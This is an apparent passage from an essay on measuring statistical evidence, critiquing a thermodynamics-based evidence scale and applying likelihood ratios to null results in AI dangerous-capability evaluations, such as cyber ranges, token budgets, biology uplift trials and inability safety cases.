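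RLR doesn't show which hypothesis the data favour, so we have to check which side of RLR's lowest point they fall on. That can give a strange answer. With 50 tosses, RLR is lowest at about 35 percent heads, while the Bayes factor is neutral at about 39 percent. By RLR, a result of 19 heads (38 percent) therefore counts as evidence for a fair coin. Yet the Bayes factor favours bias 1.4 to 1, and the best-fitting biased coin makes the result 4.3 times as probable as a fair coin does.

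### What RLR gives without any data

Vieland and Seok mistakenly write that RLR approaches zero if and only if the amount of relevant information does. With no tosses, there are no data to favour any bias over a fair coin, so the curve is flat at a height of 1. Its maximum and average are both 1, so RLR is 1. It can never be lower, because the highest point of a curve can't be below its average height.

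Vieland's 2016 paper uses the area under the curve instead of the average height. Like the average height, the area doesn't start from zero. The curve runs from 0 to 0.5, so with no data its area is 0.5 and RLR is 2.

Taking the logarithm of the version with a true average solves this problem. The logarithm is zero if and only if the curve is flat. It is zero for any number of die rolls and above zero for balanced coin tosses. This is the zero that Vieland and Seok were looking for. But they criticise researchers for switching freely between a number and its logarithm, so they would have to decide which of the two has a constant unit.

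RLR also violates one of Vieland's own patterns, that each further batch of tosses should add less evidence than the one before. The table shows RLR for runs of tails, using the true average.

| Tails in a row | RLR | Base-2 logarithm of RLR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 4.02 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 5.66 |
| 105 | 53.0 | 5.73 |

RLR grows more and more slowly for the coins Vieland used as illustrations, which landed heads 5 and 50 percent of the time. It does not slow down when every toss lands tails, which corresponds to an evaluation in which every attempt fails. In that case, five more tails add 2.3 to RLR after two tails and 2.5 after a hundred. The logarithm of RLR again behaves better, since the same five tails add 1.23 after two tails and only 0.07 after a hundred.

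Another problem is that the average, like the equal weights in a Bayes factor, depends on how we describe the bias. Suppose a coin lands tails ten times in a row. If we average evenly over its chance of heads, RLR is 5.5. If we average evenly over the square of that chance, which is its chance of landing heads twice in a row, RLR is 16.6 for the same coin and data. One of Chugg and colleagues' criteria for a measure of evidence is that it doesn't depend on such choices. Choosing what to average over affects the answer in the same way as choosing a prior probability distribution, although Vieland says that the average doesn't involve one.

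RLR has a simpler interpretation in the theory set out in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (Evans, 2024). The theory measures evidence for a value by its relative belief ratio, which is the value's probability after the data divided by its probability before. If every bias towards tails is equally probable at the start, RLR is the largest relative belief ratio that any of them reaches. For example, after 2 heads in 10 tosses, a 20 percent chance of heads is 1.7 times as probable as it was before. RLR therefore measures how strongly the data favour one bias towards tails over the others, which is useful to know but does not show whether the coin is fair.

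### Evidence as a kind of temperature

RLR came out of an attempt to copy the theory of heat. In an ideal gas, pressure, volume and temperature are related by a simple equation, and the gas's entropy can be calculated from its temperature and volume. Vieland, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Measurement of statistical evidence on an absolute scale following thermodynamic principles*, applied the same equations to coin tosses. They used the area under the curve of likelihood ratios as the volume, and the logarithm of the maximum likelihood ratio as the entropy. They then solved the equations for temperature and called the result E, for evidence. With the constants they chose,

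E = (maximum likelihood ratio / area)^(2/3),

which is the area version of RLR raised to the power of two thirds.

They then described a statistical version of Carnot's ideal engine, in which new data take the place of heat and changes in the curve take the place of work. In this system, doubling E always corresponds to the same ratio of "evidential work", so they conclude that a degree of E means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Vieland's companion paper, *An Evidential Interpretation of the 1st and 2nd Laws of Thermodynamics* (2013), argues that if the link between information and temperature has the same form in statistics as in physics, then physical temperature can itself be interpreted as the strength of statistical evidence.

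E is mathematically consistent with the equations, but that doesn't show that equal steps in E are equal amounts of evidence. Physicists could measure heat and mechanical work independently of Kelvin's scale. Vieland and colleagues have no independent way to measure evidential heat or work, because they define both through the equations they want to justify. They accept that nobody can prove their versions of the laws of thermodynamics, and expect the laws to be judged by their usefulness.

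The 2013 paper notes that E grows at the transition point and admits that this "may trouble statisticians". It explains the growth as a direct consequence of its definition of E, and even suggests that a better model might keep E constant there, as the temperature of ice stays constant while it melts. Vieland and Seok later presented the same growth as a possible advantage. The growth may still be correct, but it was a by-product of the formula, so it isn't independent support for the idea that evenly balanced data should count as more evidence as they accumulate.

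The formula also failed when Vieland and Seok extended it to a coin that might be biased in either direction. E was then lowest at exactly 50 percent heads, however many tosses there were, so it could never show evidence for a fair coin. They fixed this by subtracting a correction from the area, which they found by "informed trial and error". They noted that the new equation has the same form as the van der Waals equation for real gases. The power in the formula also depends on which hypotheses are being compared, and they chose its values by adding to a baseline they call somewhat arbitrary.

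Vieland and colleagues nevertheless describe E as a true ratio scale, on which 4 is twice as much evidence as 2. In the original comparison, between a fair coin and one biased towards tails, it takes 1.5 tails in a row to reach an E of 2, 7 to reach 4 and about 22 to reach 8 (the formula allows fractions of a toss). But the same formula gives about 1.59 with no tosses at all, so most of the first two units of evidence are there before anyone tosses the coin. Changing the arbitrary constant in the entropy only multiplies E by a fixed factor, which can't bring 1.59 down to zero. They mention that the entropy equation is inadequate for gases at very low temperatures and say that they avoid that part of the range, but that is the part that matters for an absolute zero.

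The programme has had a mixed reception. At a workshop on measurement in biology, described in Science News' *Making Data Work*, other researchers agreed that measuring evidence was a serious problem. Some, including Thomas Hansen of the University of Oslo, a co-author of *Measurement and Meaning in Biology*, wondered whether the analogy with heat was necessary. They suggested that if the new measure worked, researchers could justify it without mentioning thermodynamics. Vieland replied that "this is more than an analogy" and that she expected a deep mathematical connection. *Measuring statistical evidence using relative belief* (Evans, 2016) gives the approach one sentence in a survey of alternatives. Vieland and Seok wrote in 2023 that it is difficult to convince statisticians that they need a better understanding of evidence.

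### Evidence for a third hypothesis

The case against the logarithm doesn't depend on RLR, the proposed replacement, so it could be right even though RLR has problems. But the die and coin examples have a simpler explanation. As balanced tosses accumulate, the growing evidence is for a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair.

With 10 heads in 20 tosses, the likelihood ratio for a fair coin over one that lands heads a quarter of the time is

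(1/2)²⁰ / [(1/4)¹⁰ × (3/4)¹⁰] = (4/3)¹⁰,

or about 18. The ratio over a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time is the same. With 50 heads in 100 tosses, both ratios are about 1.8 million. The die favours none of the three hypotheses over another, however often we roll it.

So ordinary likelihood ratios already reflect the difference that Vieland noticed. The evidence against both of her hypotheses is increasing, as she says, but only in comparison with some other hypothesis. The tosses still give no reason to prefer one of her two hypotheses to the other. If we knew that the coin was one of those two, then after 50 heads in 100 tosses we would be exactly as unsure which it was as we were at the start.

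Evans's relative belief ratio gives the same answer. Suppose a coin's chance of heads can only be 1/4 or 3/4, and the two are equally probable. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, each still has a probability of 50 percent, which Evans counts as no evidence either way. Now suppose the coin could also be fair, and all three possibilities start at one third. The same tosses lower the probability of each biased value from 33 to 5 percent and raise the probability that the coin is fair to 90 percent. Whether balanced data are evidence against a hypothesis therefore depends on which other hypotheses we allow.

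A fair coin can't be the third hypothesis if it is already one of the two being compared, as when we ask whether a coin is fair or biased by an unknown amount. But "biased" covers many hypotheses, and the data may strongly favour some and count against others. For example, Kager and Meester's 460 heads in 1,000 tosses favour a 46 percent chance of heads over a fair coin by a factor of about 25, and a fair coin over a 30 percent chance of heads by a factor of more than 10²³. Yet the tosses barely distinguish a fair coin from an even spread of all possible chances of heads, because the evidence for a slight bias and the evidence against a large one almost cancel when we average over every possible bias.

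Vieland and Seok still have a good point about reporting. A reviewer who sees only "zero bits" can't tell whether the evaluators collected no relevant data or a lot of data supporting a hypothesis between the two compared. The reviewer needs the likelihood ratios for other hypotheses, or the whole likelihood curve. That is a reason to publish more numbers, but not to change the zero for the original comparison.

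Making evidence grow at the transition point also creates a problem. Chugg and colleagues report that both likelihoodists and Bayesians want the same score to mean the same strength of evidence whatever the sample size. A likelihood ratio of 1 meets this condition, because it always means that the data are equally probable under both hypotheses. It would not meet the condition if a ratio of 1 from a thousand tosses were more evidence than a ratio of 1 from ten. We would also have to say what the additional evidence supported, since it doesn't favour either hypothesis over the other.

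### Amount and direction as separate quantities

Several philosophers have distinguished missing data from balanced data without changing what "zero evidence" means. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from what he called the weight of the argument for it. New relevant evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight, because we have more to base our judgement on.

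He gave the example of drawing a ball from an urn. In one case, we know that half the balls are white. In the other, we know only that each ball is white or black, and have no reason to expect either colour. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument has more weight in the first. (This is not I. J. Good's "weight of evidence", which can go down as well as up.)

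The philosopher Karl Popper used a similar case to object to the idea that probability measures rational belief. Suppose we have never tossed a certain coin and give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads. We then learn that in a million tosses of the coin, almost exactly half landed heads. We still give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads, so the million tosses seem irrelevant to it. Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence, because the result is about as good as evidence for a fair coin could be.

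The philosopher James Joyce answers this kind of objection in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). He distinguishes the balance of the evidence (how far it favours a hypothesis or its rivals) from its weight (how much relevant evidence there is). Weight may not change the probability we assign to an outcome of the next toss, but it changes how firmly we hold to that probability when new data arrive.

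Suppose we start by treating every chance of heads, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. The probability that the next toss is heads is then 50 percent, and five heads in a row raise it to 86 percent. The probability is also 50 percent after 10 heads in 20 tosses, but five more heads then raise it to only 59 percent. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, five more heads raise it from 50 to only 50.2 percent. Popper's million tosses therefore made our estimate much harder to shift.

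Weight and balance are enough to describe the die and coin examples. The die rolls have no weight for a question about the coin, while a thousand balanced tosses have a lot of weight and a balance of zero. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures balance, so it should be zero in both cases. The absolute zero that Vieland and Seok describe, which occurs only when there is no relevant information, is zero weight. They come close to saying this in a footnote, where they call RLR's behaviour "reminiscent" of Keynes's weight of argument.

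Vieland and Seok's example of a signed ratio scale, the left–right asymmetry of an animal, supports the same conclusion. A small animal with 3-centimetre horns on both sides scores zero, and so does a large one with 30-centimetre horns. Nobody concludes from this that the asymmetry scale has the wrong zero, because an animal's size needs a separate measurement.

Vieland and Seok could reply that "evidence" should mean weight, or some combination of weight and balance, and they are free to define it that way. But a reviewer updating her odds that a model has a capability needs the balance, because she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. Weight is more useful when she is deciding whether to ask for another test.

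Evans also uses two numbers, but in a different way. The relative belief ratio shows whether the data favour a hypothesis, and a separate calculation shows how strongly we should believe what the data indicate. He denies that strength has a universal scale. In his example, someone picks one object at random from a million, and we learn only that it is among a particular thousand. Each of those thousand objects is now 1,000 times more likely to be the chosen one, an increase that counts as decisive on one popular scale for Bayes factors. Yet the probability for each is still only one in a thousand, so Evans considers the evidence very weak.

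This example won't persuade anyone who distinguishes evidence from belief. The information multiplied the probability by 1,000, and the result is still low because the probability started at one in a million. Strength in Evans's sense differs from both balance and weight because it depends on how probable the hypothesis is after all the data are in.

### Balanced results in capability tests

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1 percent or 10 percent of the time. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio for the lower rate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success divides it by 10. The transition point is the proportion of successes at which these effects cancel:

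ln(1.1) / [ln(1.1) + ln(10)] = 0.0397,

or about 4 successes in 100 attempts.

A model that succeeds 4 times in 100 therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a 1 percent or a 10 percent success rate is correct. But it gives quite good evidence that both are wrong, because the result favours a 4 percent rate over each of them by a factor of about 13. With 40 successes in 1,000 attempts, those factors are around 100 billion or more. If the evaluators reported only that the test could not distinguish the two rates, readers might wrongly conclude that the test had been too small. More attempts would be unlikely to help, since the model's rate is probably about 4 percent, and the evaluators would do better to ask whether that rate is dangerous.

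The transition point, the observed success rate at which the data favour neither of two hypothesised rates, lies between those rates and is therefore above zero, so a run with no successes is never evenly balanced. A single failure favours a 1 percent rate over a 10 percent rate by a factor of 1.1, and 50 failures favour it by about 117. If the lower rate is exactly zero, there is no transition point, because any success rules that rate out and every failure favours it.

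A score of zero is therefore zero evidence only if, as with the die, the test could not have distinguished a capable model from an incapable one. Evaluators can't dismiss a run of failures on a working test as balanced data, even if the evidence is weak.

Looking at more than the score reveals an exception, as with the model that ran out of tokens after 31 of 32 attack steps. If capable and incapable models were equally likely to produce exactly that record, it would favour neither hypothesis, even though it contains a lot of information about what the model can do.

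By contrast, a null result from a study with human participants can easily be balanced. Suppose researchers compare two hypotheses, that access makes no difference and that it raises scores by 10 percentage points. If the estimated difference is 5 points, it is halfway between the two predictions and the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the size of the trial. The table uses a normal approximation to compare three trials with this result.

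| Standard error | p-value for no effect | Ratio for no effect over 10 points | Ratio for 5 points over either | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.53 | 1 | 1.2 | −11 to 21 |
| 4 points | 0.21 | 1 | 2.2 | −3 to 13 |
| 2 points | 0.012 | 1 | 23 | 1 to 9 |

The trials with standard errors of 8 and 4 points would both count as null results, because neither difference is statistically significant. Yet neither trial is evidence that access makes no difference rather than that it makes a 10-point difference. A developer who cited either as a sign of safety would be treating balanced data as favourable.

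The trial with a standard error of 2 points is just as neutral between no effect and 10 points, but it contains far more information. Its confidence interval excludes both values, and it is fairly strong evidence that the true effect is between them. In the trial with a standard error of 8 points, the interval includes everything from a substantial harm to a very large benefit. The researchers in that trial need more participants, about 16 times as many to reduce the standard error to 2 points. The researchers in the more precise trial need to decide whether a 5-point improvement is enough to matter.

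## What published null results show

Evaluators seldom publish the probability that a test would detect a capability if the model had it, so readers of a null result have to estimate that probability from the test's design. The estimate often depends on which claim about the capability's absence they are considering. The easiest case to analyse is a model that ran out of computing budget.

### Failures caused by a small budget

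A model working on a long task uses tokens for every command it writes and every result it reads. If it reaches the evaluators' token limit before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure. AISI raised its limits and found, in *More compute, more capability*, that models solved around 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks only with limits of 10 million tokens or more. Some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, with a limit below 30 million.

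In the tests described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), ten models made five attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Five models made five attempts at "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million. The researchers recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so a long attempt also shows whether the model would have succeeded with a smaller budget. For example, a success after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million.

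Statisticians call data like this censored. After a failure at 10 million tokens, we know that 10 million weren't enough, but not whether 12 million would have been or whether the model could never have succeeded. If every model that can complete "The Last Ones" needs at least 30 million tokens, all models will fail at 10 million, whether or not they could complete it with more, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, as with Eddington's net.

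Repeating a test doesn't make up for a token budget that is too small. An evaluator with a billion tokens could make a hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" with 10 million tokens each, or ten attempts with 100 million each. A hundred failures at the smaller budget would be almost no evidence of whether the model could complete the range at the larger one. Ten failures at the larger budget would put the model's success rate at that budget below about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

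The 30-million-token figure is itself a kind of null result, because it means only that AISI saw no success below that budget. Suppose AISI had seen ten completed runs, all of which used at least 30 million tokens. Up to 26 percent of successful runs might still need fewer. A model that succeeds in three of ten full-length attempts, as Mythos Preview did in April, would then succeed in at most about 8 percent of attempts capped at 30 million. One failure at that cap would be at most 1.08 times as likely from a model that can't do the task as from this one, and ten failures would be at most a little over twice as likely. Failures at that cap are therefore very weak evidence that the capability is absent, though they may not be exactly zero evidence.

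If the models together eventually solved 80 percent of the narrow tasks, the 8 percent figure would mean that a tenth of the tasks they could solve needed at least 10 million tokens. If every model then failed a randomly chosen task with slightly less than 10 million tokens, that result would be 10 times as likely if none of them could solve it with 50 million as if at least one could. A budget can therefore be large enough for most tasks in a suite while failures on the longest ones are still worthless as evidence.

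AISI found a way to predict which tasks these will be. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person takes to do it, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A 20-hour task such as "The Last Ones" should therefore need about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, so evaluators can use it to identify a budget that is probably too small, but not to prove that a budget is large enough.

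### Claims limited to a budget

A model's failure at 10 million tokens is ordinary evidence that it can't do the task *within 10 million tokens*. Whether it could succeed with a larger budget is irrelevant to that claim.

This narrower claim matters if attackers face a similar limit. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at low budgets are informative about attackers with few resources, while results at high budgets show what wealthier ones could do. But the price of tokens keeps falling, so a claim about 10 million tokens becomes less reassuring every year, even if it stays true, because more people can afford 100 million.

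Results at different token budgets can differ without contradicting each other. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take people about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, the estimate for the same model was about 4 hours. The first estimate correctly indicated that the model couldn't reliably do two-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model couldn't do them at all.

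Evaluators can check whether a model's score is still rising when its tokens run out. If it is, more tokens would probably raise it further. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points on average. A failure on SWE-Bench Pro at 16 million tokens is therefore decent evidence that the model would also fail at 30 million in the same set-up.

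A flat curve can mislead if the score is still zero, though. An evaluator who counted only complete attacks on "The Last Ones" would see a flat line at zero up to 30 million tokens, with no sign that a larger budget would help. McFadyen and colleagues used a more informative measure, the number of the range's 32 steps that a model finished. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly stopped improving by 100 million tokens. They think it had reached the limit of its ability, which would make its failure to complete the range better evidence of inability than a failure by a model that was still improving. They also warn that a different set-up might have raised a score that had levelled off.

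A token budget large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. AISI also found that newer models gain more from additional tokens. If evaluators measure a test's detection probability with an older positive control and keep the budget fixed, they may overestimate how well the test detects what a newer model could do with a larger budget.

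### A laboratory trial with nine successes

A study with human participants can produce a null result even if nobody runs out of tokens and some people succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

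Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modeled the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The preregistered primary outcome was completing the three central tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The p-value for the hypothesis that models gave no benefit was 0.759. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

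Only nine of the trial's 153 participants completed the central tasks, and the comparison depends mostly on those nine. If access to models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If access doubled the odds of success, about six of the nine should have had models. Four did, a result about 2.4 times as probable if access had no effect as if it doubled the odds. The table repeats the calculation for other effect sizes.

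| If models multiplied the odds of success by | Expected share of completers with models | Likelihood ratio for no effect | Bits of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 67% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 75% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 83% | 29 | 4.9 |

The primary outcome is therefore fairly strong evidence against a fivefold increase in the odds, weak evidence against a doubling, and close to zero evidence against a 50 percent increase.

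The actual counts are stronger evidence than the fact that the result was "not significant", because the group with models did slightly worse. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting doubled odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting tripled odds. With a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, a non-significant result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if models have no effect as if they double the odds, and only about 3.5 times as likely as if they triple them.

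The trial is much better evidence about how often novices succeed at all. Its designers had assumed that 40.4 percent of participants with models and 18.8 percent of the others would complete the central tasks, or about 31 and 14 people. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. Only four of the 77 participants with models succeeded, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their success rate at about 11.5 percent. The data therefore clearly rule out the success rates that most people had expected of novices with models, even though they can barely distinguish no effect from a moderate one.

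### What the other outcomes add

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its prior assumptions, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies in that interval and an 85.5 percent probability that access helps at all. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

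If the model's prior made help and harm equally likely, the data favour help over harm by about 6 to 1. But they barely distinguish no benefit from a doubling, because the estimate is almost exactly 1.41, the midpoint between ratios of 1 and 2 on a log scale. If we treat the interval as a normal curve on that scale and ignore the influence of the prior, the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is about 1.1. The same rough calculation favours no effect over a fourfold increase by about 100 to 1.

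Although the trial found no significant effect, its pooled data are moderate evidence that models help a little, almost no evidence on whether they double success, and strong evidence against a fourfold benefit on average. A developer who reported only the lack of a significant effect could therefore mislead readers, and so could a critic who dismissed the whole trial as too small.

The secondary outcomes mostly point towards a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). The second comparison is less trustworthy despite its smaller p-value, because it leaves out people who stopped coming after random assignment. If having a model affected who stayed, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.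 Hong and colleagues also analysed several tasks separately, which made it more likely that at least one would show a small p-value by chance.

They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. But the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has normally completed the first four, so a few people who start well can put their group ahead at every later step. The researchers also analyzed the furthest step each person reached and estimated a probability of 81 to 96 percent that models helped, depending on the task. This is consistent with models helping novices to get started without helping many of them to finish.

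The participants may also not have used everything the models could do. Forty percent of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since later models and better tools could help more. The trial is close to zero evidence about what a trained user could achieve with a model from late 2026.

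### Biology tasks on a computer

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large benefit with models from about the same time. Novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with models beat the experts, who had worked without models.

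The study has its own weaknesses. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each under one condition. Ten people are too few to show how widely novices differ, however many questions they answer. The participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

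These weaknesses probably don't explain a fourfold difference, but the result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people gave correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured whether people's cells survived and their samples passed inspection. If a task requires both knowledge and manual skill, and most novices lack the skill, a large gain in knowledge may hardly change how many finish.

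The computer study is a partial positive control for the laboratory trial. It shows that models of that period contained useful biological knowledge and that novices could extract some of it, so the trial's null result is unlikely to be due to a complete lack of either. It doesn't show that the trial could have detected a practical benefit, because no group in either study received help known to improve laboratory work. A group with a human tutor would have been a better control.

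Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. A study with novices therefore tests how well they use a model, and a null result can't establish the limit of what the model knows.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to break into Zero Energy, the simulated company network, were consistent with an earlier null result. OpenAI had reported in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model could find vulnerabilities and build parts of attacks but had not completed an autonomous attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

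AISI built the Zero Energy range to be difficult. Models had to discover their own weak route through it, whereas in earlier ranges the designers had planted one for them to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the work of creating and hardening the range lasted five months. Every one of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs succeeded, as did all 11 runs that GPT-6 Astra completed. AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

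The earlier failures were evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra's later successes don't change that, just as a better student passing an exam doesn't show that a student who failed it knew the material. The successes do show that the broader claim, "models can't do this", was false within months.

The Astra models' successes make the failures more informative. A reviewer who had seen only the failures might have thought there was an even chance that the range was impossible to complete or its scoring was broken, which would have capped the likelihood ratio at 2. The successes remove that cap for anyone who accepts that AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way.

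GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, so the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate is about 76 percent. A model that able would fail a run at most 24 percent of the time. Each failure by GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore at least 4.2 times as likely if it can't solve the range as if it is as able as GPT-6 Astra, and three independent failures are at least 74 times as likely.

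A failed run is only 1.05 times as likely from a model that cannot do the task as from one that succeeds in one run in 20. An attacker who could try 50 times with the second model would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

Budget is another possible explanation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Of the models that did succeed, GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If GPT-5.6 Sol were slower than GPT-6 Astra by the same proportion, it would need about 118 hours and $1,100. There is no particular reason to expect that pattern to continue, and the older model may simply have been unable to find a way in. But its failures are much closer to zero evidence that no budget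 or prompt would have worked than they are to zero evidence that it couldn't solve the range under AISI's conditions.

A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures are stronger evidence that it couldn't have broken in from outside. If only the Astra models had it, their success rates overstate how well the test would have detected the same ability in GPT-5.6 Sol.

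The failures were almost no evidence about what the next model would do, and AISI itself had expected the range to last much longer. A small improvement in individual skills can produce a sudden change in the result of a long attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average scores on short exercises in simulated network attacks of 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If an attack needed 30 steps in a row and allowed no second attempts, a model that passed each step 94 percent of the time would finish only 16 percent of attacks, while one that never failed a step would finish them all. Real attacks allow retries and the exercises differ from Zero Energy, so this isn't an estimate for either model, but it shows why a score of zero on a complete attack may give little warning that the next model will succeed.

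The short exercises and other partial tests gave more warning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the older model solved 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite and 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once. It also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. These results showed that the model already had many of the skills needed for a complete attack, even though it failed on hardened targets.

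In Irregular's assessment, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This null result is harder to reconcile with AISI's findings because both concern the same model. AISI says its results show that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. Both can be right, since the targets were different and Zero Energy had no security staff to notice an intruder. But Irregular's result doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is unable to break into well-defended networks that Irregular didn't test.

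## How developers and reviewers argue from null results to safety

OpenAI relied on a null result when it classified GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation published with the release, rates all three models in the family High for cybersecurity. OpenAI kept them below Critical because the models could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets in testing.

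In what safety researchers call an inability argument, a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous and concludes that it is safe enough without the safeguards that the capability would require.

### AISI's template

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out such an argument for cyberattacks in their *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. AISI points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a model is safe is making an inability argument, usually without spelling it out.

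A developer following the template first divides cyber risk into risk models, each with an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one of AISI's examples, an AI system helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to examine only the easiest risk models, because an AI system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones.

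The developer then chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. AISI, for example, uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the AI system has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Expert opinion or baseline experiments can justify the choice of tasks. The tests come next and may be automated or may measure how much the system helps people. Finally, the developer has to explain why the tests were adequate, with evidence that poor elicitation did not hide what the system can do.

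An error at any step can let a dangerous model fail every test. For example, the shortcut of examining only the easiest risks works only if we know which ones a model would find easiest. We may get this wrong, because AISI's own cyber tests show that models and people don't always find the same tasks hard.

Suppose a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of three things: that the developer picked the right risks, that the proxy tasks represent them, and that the elicitation was adequate. If these doubts are independent, there is a 73 percent chance that all three steps are sound. If any unsound step would make a dangerous model fail every task, the null result can favour absence by a factor of at most 1/0.27, or 3.7, however many tasks the developer uses. At 99 percent for each step, the limit rises to about 34.

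### Results close to the threshold

AISI considers the template a good argument for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. Developers become less sure that the tests capture the real danger, that the threshold is in the right place, and that the model showed its full ability.

A simple calculation shows why these doubts matter more near the threshold. Suppose a score of 60 percent on the proxy tasks marks the point of danger, and a model's measured score differs from the score that reflects its real-world ability by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The last column shows the results if the threshold should have been 50.

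| Measured score | Chance that the true score is 60 or more | Chance that it is 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 740 |
| 40 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 |
| 50 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

All three models score below 60, so a developer could truthfully describe each as "below the threshold", but that description would hide a large difference in risk.

For more capable models, AISI expects developers to add other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse, but it expects these to include some claims about inability too. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

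### Righetti's one-directional tests

In a 2024 essay for Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, Luca Righetti argued that failures on dangerous-capability tests are easier to interpret than successes. "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", he wrote, but if it succeeds, we still don't know whether it is dangerous.

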